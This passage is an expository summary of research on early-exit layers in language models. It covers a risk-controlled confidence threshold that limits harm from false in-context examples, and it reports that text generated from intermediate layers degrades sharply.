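A fairer test of early stopping has to fix the rule in advance, without knowing whether the examples in a prompt are true. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, did this with Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and versions of both trained for early stopping. All showed overthinking. Their system stops at the first layer where the most probable label passes a confidence threshold. If no layer passes it, the system discards the examples and uses the complete model's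 answer to the question alone. They set the threshold on separate data so that

average (error with examples and early stopping − error of the complete model without examples) ≤ ε

With ε at 0.05, a model that scores 70% without examples should score at least 65% on new prompts of the same kind. This limit held in all of Wynn and colleagues' tests, which used mixtures of true and false examples. On some tasks, one threshold kept at least 95% of the benefit of true examples and still beat the full model on false ones. On others, more protection against false examples meant less benefit from true ones. The researchers also had to prevent the system from stopping in the first half of the layers, where its predictions were often confident but wrong.

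Early stopping therefore has some practical value, but the middle layers may give better answers than the last one only because the examples have affected them less. Leaving false examples out of the prompt also improved the complete model's answers.

Keeping the late layers matters much more when a model writes text than when it chooses a label. In *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026), a 24-layer model that produced every token from layer 12 had a perplexity of 178, compared with 1.70 for the complete model. Mistakes accumulated in the layer-12 output, which typically stayed coherent for only about eight tokens.
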